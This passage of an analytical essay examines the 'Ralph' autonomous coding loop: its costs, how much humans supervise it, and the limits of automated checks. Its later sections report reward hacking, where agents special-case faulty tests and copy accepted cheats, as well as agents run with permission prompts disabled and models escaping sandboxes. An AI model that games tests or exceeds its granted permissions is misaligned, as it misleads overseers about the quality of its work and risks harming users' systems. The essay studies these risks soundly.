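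The plain Ralph loop found a valid design in 29 runs, with an average capacity of 72 ampere-hours. A second system added a progress summary and an instruction for the agent to question its approach, which raised the average to 106. In the third, a separate agent reviewed progress and suggested a strategy, and the average reached 141. The best design in any run held 192.5. All three systems averaged about nine attempts, although the researchers didn't count the reviewing agent's extra model use.

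The plain loop more often dealt with overheating by spreading the battery cells out, which leaves room for fewer of them. Adding cells in parallel works better, because the pack holds more charge and each cell carries less current. The pack also runs cooler, since a cell's heat output is proportional to the square of its current. The agent was told to stop only when it couldn't meaningfully improve the design, but it often stopped at one that was just good enough.

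In this loop, unlike Huntley's, the agent sees all its earlier designs and the feedback on them. The experiment therefore can't show whether a fresh context would have helped the agent drop a poor idea or led it to try the same idea again. It does support adding a second agent to question the first one's approach.

Even a good supervisor doesn't solve everything, though. *LoopArena* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the coding agent the same and varies the supervisor, the model that gives the agent instructions after each round and decides when to stop. The best strict success rate on full software tasks was 24.69%.

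### What $10.42 an hour leaves out

Huntley puts the price of a loop at $10.42 an hour and likes to compare it with a fast-food worker's wage. Horthy traces the figure to the hackathon, where the team divided the bill by the hours the agents ran. It therefore covers the cost of running a Sonnet agent, but not the work of the people who wrote the specifications, set up the servers, watched the loop, reviewed the code and finished the ports.

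An engineer's time can easily cost more than the agent. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends one hour writing a specification and two hours reviewing the result of an eight-hour run. The agent costs $83 and the engineer $300, or about $48 in total for each hour the agent worked. If the engineer discards the result and starts again, the total for the second run should include the cost of the first.

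The amount of work an agent does in an hour also varies. In Steyer's trial, Sonnet 5 took 135 minutes and cost $22.21 at list prices, or just under $10 an hour. Gemini 3.5 Flash on a low setting cost about $19 an hour but finished in seven minutes, for $2.26. Anyone choosing by the hourly rate would have picked Sonnet and paid almost ten times as much for the same feature, though Sonnet's code was better.

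Total spending can be far higher than the hackathon's, even at a low hourly rate, if nobody stops the agent. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost less than $6 an hour but came to $2,600. The title of Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* refers to bills of $10,000 a week for coding agents in general. At RepoMirror's rate, that would pay for between five and six loops running day and night.

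A fairer comparison would be based on results. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes finding the amount of money at which people and an agent make the same progress on a task. For RepoMirror, that would mean seeing how far a developer could take the same ports for $800, then testing both versions.

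## How much the agent does alone, and the objections to leaving it alone

CURSED took more than the one simple prompt that Huntley credited in September 2025, when he wrote that Claude had been free for three months to implement anything it liked. The building prompt he printed in his July post has about two dozen numbered instructions.

Within a pass, the agent picks a task, writes and tests the code, and pushes the result to the online repository on its own. Huntley even lets the agent choose the order of work, because he thinks language models are good at setting priorities. In the podcast interview, he says that an agent building a new application from specifications will start with logging and get to the database later, without anyone telling it to.

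The loop can run overnight without Huntley, but he still works on the project before and between passes. He settles the requirements, adds an instruction for each bad habit he notices, and rescues or discards builds that the loop can't repair. He also watches the to-do list "like a hawk" and often throws it out. He doesn't say how many hours this took.

It's less clear how much that supervisor needs to know. Huntley wrote that skilled operators could fix the rest of CURSED, meaning people with compiler experience who would guide Claude and not let it "just rip unattended". Yet he had never written a compiler himself. CURSED suggests that an experienced programmer can use the loop to make a lot of progress in an unfamiliar field, but may still need a specialist to finish the job.

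### What changed between July 2025 and January 2026

In July 2025 Huntley limited the loop to greenfield projects and expected it to get about 90% of the way. He called the idea that a tool could do everything without an engineer "horseshit". In January 2026 he wrote that software development was dead and that he had killed it.

These positions are closer than they sound. He uses "development" to mean typing code and "engineering" to mean designing the system that keeps a loop from doing damage. In July he had predicted that Ralph would displace a large majority of software engineers on greenfield projects. In January he still wanted engineers, but said he would hire only those who could show what they had built with these methods.

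His own practice changed more. In the interview, Huntley describes agents that push changes straight to the main version of the code, which goes live in under 30 seconds. He doesn't review the code. If something breaks, the error goes back to the agent to fix. On 17 January he announced that a loop testing Loom, his project for self-improving software, had found a faulty feature, fixed it, deployed the fix and checked that it worked. This seems to conflict with his refusal to use Ralph on existing code, because a live system is existing code. Perhaps he sees Loom as different because he designed it for loops. The July post still includes the old limits, although he has edited it since.

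One of his reasons is that the models got better. He remembers Sonnet 3.5 as "a squirrel on cocaine with a chef's knife" that would wreck a code base if he looked away.

Huntley's other reason is that an engineer can build a safeguard around each known failure, which leaves less for a person to watch. If an agent might delete a database, he would deny it permission to do so, add tests and log every change to the data. For new features, he suggests feature flags, which turn new code on or off without another release. He doesn't recommend dropping code review everywhere, but he thinks many product teams will have to, because colleagues who can each generate a 40,000-line change in a couple of hours can't read each other's work.

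This is sensible engineering, but it works best on failures that someone has already seen. A first failure does little harm in Loom, which Huntley tells everyone else not to use, but could do a lot in a payment system. His experience with Loom is therefore weak evidence that a company with customers could work the same way.

### Who has to maintain the code

Ronacher finds loop-written code hard to understand and too defensive, full of guards against situations that should never arise. He likes loops for experiments, measurements and other work that doesn't need to last, and for mechanical translation, where a test can check the result. He is uneasy about using them for lasting code. He writes that engineers used to try to understand a system as a machine, whereas people who rely on loops treat it more like an organism, monitoring it and responding to symptoms without really knowing how it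 works.

When people raise maintainability, Huntley asks "by whom?" He sees no reason to judge code by whether humans can maintain it if another loop can change it when needed. Ball agrees in *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026), though he has a commercial interest in the answer because he works on Amp, the coding agent that Huntley once helped build. He writes that code review is already dead and that nobody has proved "good code" will matter once people stop modifying most of it. It makes no difference to an agent, for instance, whether lines are 80 columns wide. Ball even suggests that unit tests might die out, which would remove one of the main safeguards in Huntley's method.

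They are right about line widths, but the argument is weaker for program structure. maevyn.codes' *The Decoherence Trap* (2026) describes how a system can accumulate parts that each make sense alone but duplicate or contradict one another, until most of the work of making a change is reconciling them. Agents have this problem too. If a program represents a customer in three ways, the agent has to find all three and fit them into its context window, and if it misses one, it may write a fourth. In his prompt, Huntley demands "single sources of truth" and forbids adapters, pieces of code that translate between incompatible parts, so in practice he does care about maintainability, at least to keep the loop working.

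Ronacher also argues that people should still be able to understand the code, because trade restrictions or rising prices may cut a team off from the models it depends on. If only a machine can maintain the software, that team can no longer maintain it. Huntley's reply assumes that another loop will always be available and affordable.

Ronacher expects loops to spread whether he likes them or not. Attackers and security researchers will run them against other people's software, and maintainers will need machines to deal with the reports. He cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers already struggle to keep up with reports, most of them now AI-generated. Small teams that use loops may also outpace larger ones that don't.

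He worries most about people giving up their judgement. When a harness decides that the work is finished and another model confirms it, he feels reduced to a messenger. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, proposes a middle course in which people stop inspecting everything agents produce and instead improve the specifications, checks and guidance the agents work with. Huntley did something close to this with CURSED. The approach preserves human judgement only if someone still looks at enough of the output to notice when the checks aren't working.

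Horthy has promoted Ralph since 2025 but now also criticizes taking loops too far. *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, an essay on Osmani's website, recommends Horthy's talk "Harness Engineering is not Enough: Why Software Factories Fail". The essay uses "software factory" to mean the loop at scale.

### Why persistence doesn't guarantee correct work

A loop with no limit on attempts will usually produce something that passes its checks, but the result may still be wrong. Suppose the loop repeats a task until the check accepts the result, each attempt is correct with probability *p*, and the check catches wrong work with probability *d*. Assume also that the check always accepts correct work and that attempts are independent.

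Out of 100 attempts with *p* = 0.3, 30 are right and 70 are wrong. A check that catches 90% of wrong work lets 7 of the 70 through. The check therefore accepts 37 attempts, of which 30, or 81%, are right. In general, the share of accepted work that is right is:

`p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))`

If the check catches only half of the wrong work, it accepts 35 bad attempts along with the 30 good ones, and the share of accepted work that is right falls to 46%. Running more passes doesn't change that share. With the better check, the loop has a 99% chance of getting something accepted within ten passes, but the accepted work still has an 81% chance of being right.

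| Chance that a pass is right (*p*) | Chance that the check catches wrong work (*d*) | Share of accepted work that is right | Average passes until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 46% | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 81% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 98% | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 95% | 1.1 |

The weak check also makes the loop look more productive, because it accepts work sooner. The last row supports Huntley's point about better models, because a model that is usually right needs less checking. But small error rates add up over a project. If each accepted task has an 81% chance of being right, the chance that ten are all right is about 12%.

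Real passes aren't independent, because they read the same specifications and often run on the same model. A wrong specification, like the faulty keyword definition in CURSED, can cause the same error in every pass. Checks can also reject correct work, for example when a test fails at random, which lowers the share of accepted work that is correct.

The formula also leaves out later repairs, which Huntley relies on heavily. He asks users to have faith in "eventual consistency", the idea that later passes will find and fix what earlier ones got wrong. Later passes can do this if something exposes the mistake, such as a new test, a corrected specification or a user's complaint. Rerunning a check on work it has already accepted adds nothing unless the check gives inconsistent results.

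### Running with the permission prompts off

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs commands that could do harm. If nobody is there to answer, the loop stalls, so people who leave loops running often turn off the permission requests with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. The agent can then do whatever the user's account allows, including deleting files outside the project or sending passwords to another computer. It might do so by mistake, or because a web page or downloaded package contained malicious instructions.

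In his prompt for CURSED, Huntley tells the agent to run `git add -A`, which includes every new or changed file that the project isn't set to ignore, and then to push the result to the online repository. If one of those files contains passwords and the repository is public, the agent publishes the passwords, and discarding the commit afterwards doesn't make them secret again.

In the interview, Huntley says he runs his agents on a dedicated machine, where they have full administrator rights. Using a separate machine protects his other computers and lets him wipe that machine if necessary. It doesn't protect the live service, because the agents can deploy to it. Anyone copying his setup also needs to limit the passwords and network access on the machine. A beginner is probably safest running the loop in a disposable virtual machine that holds a copy of the code and no passwords for anything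 important.

Newer models seem less likely to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest model escaped less often in controlled tests. These results don't justify giving a loop unrestricted access, because a long-running loop gives the agent many chances to do harm.

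### Whether one pass can teach the next to cheat

The formula assumes that wrong work is accidental, but an agent can also write code specifically to fool the check, which is called reward hacking. For instance, if a test expects the wrong answer for one input, the agent can add a special case that returns that answer. On later passes, the agent finds this code in the project with a commit that marks it as finished.

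*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy such cheats from their teammates. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, and was told not to cheat. In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

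These were teammates working on the same problem, whereas a Ralph loop runs one agent after another, usually on different tasks. In the experiment closest to a Ralph loop, a fresh agent received a new problem and only the notes of an earlier agent. If the earlier agent had seen a cheat accepted, the fresh one cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% otherwise. Within one continuous conversation, the rates were 70% and 32%, so starting fresh removed most of the effect.

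This result is encouraging for the Ralph loop, but the fresh agent didn't see the earlier agent's code, and a Ralph pass does. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat on the same problem and presented it as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 copied it. A Ralph loop is closer to this situation when it returns to an unfinished task.

The wording of the prompt may affect whether an agent cheats, even when it has no cheat to copy. When agents working alone read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. In the first experiment, which didn't include that sentence, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Huntley's prompt similarly tells the agent to commit when the tests pass, but nobody has tested whether his wording has the same effect.

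Whether an agent copies a cheat depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary use of Claude Code. He set up a small program for calculating sales tax, with a test that no tax rate could satisfy. In some versions, the code already contained a special case with a comment claiming that a reviewer had approved it. In 200 runs with two smaller Claude models, no agent added a special case of its own. But in the 80 runs where the code the agents were working on already contained one, none removed it.

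Mawer's test is small and artificial, but the second result may matter more for a Ralph loop. Huntley trusts in eventual consistency, which requires later passes to clean up after earlier ones, and these agents left an obvious hack alone, though nobody had asked them to look for hacks. Huntley's planning prompt tells the agent to search for placeholders and minimal implementations, and a similar instruction might have helped.

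### One process or many agents

Huntley wrote in 2025 that systems of several communicating agents were unnecessary, and in January 2026 he quoted that passage to people who were getting carried away. He objected to independent agents that have to negotiate with one another, but his own prompts allow hundreds of subagents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) partly supports him. It finds that agents work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, which is how Ralph's subagents work. They have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers without a hierarchy.

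But large teams of agents can now do work that nobody has shown a single Ralph loop doing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote the proof largely autonomously in 11 days, using Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), dozens of agents did the work, and a team of 1,000 agents using a newer model later reproduced the result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model took 30 hours.

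Huntley had written that multi-agent systems weren't needed "at this stage", but for work on this scale they are now needed. Splitting a proof among many agents is practical because each intermediate theorem has an exact statement that other agents can use without knowing how it was proved, but most software is harder to divide.

The proof also had a far better check than most software projects have. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier steps, so for mathematical errors *d* is effectively 1, and everything it accepts is valid however often the agents fail. People still have to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean is the one Fermat stated, but they don't have to read 13 million lines. This supports Huntley when he asks why humans should be the measure. A web shop or a payroll system has no comparable checker, because no test suite can fully describe what its owners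 want.
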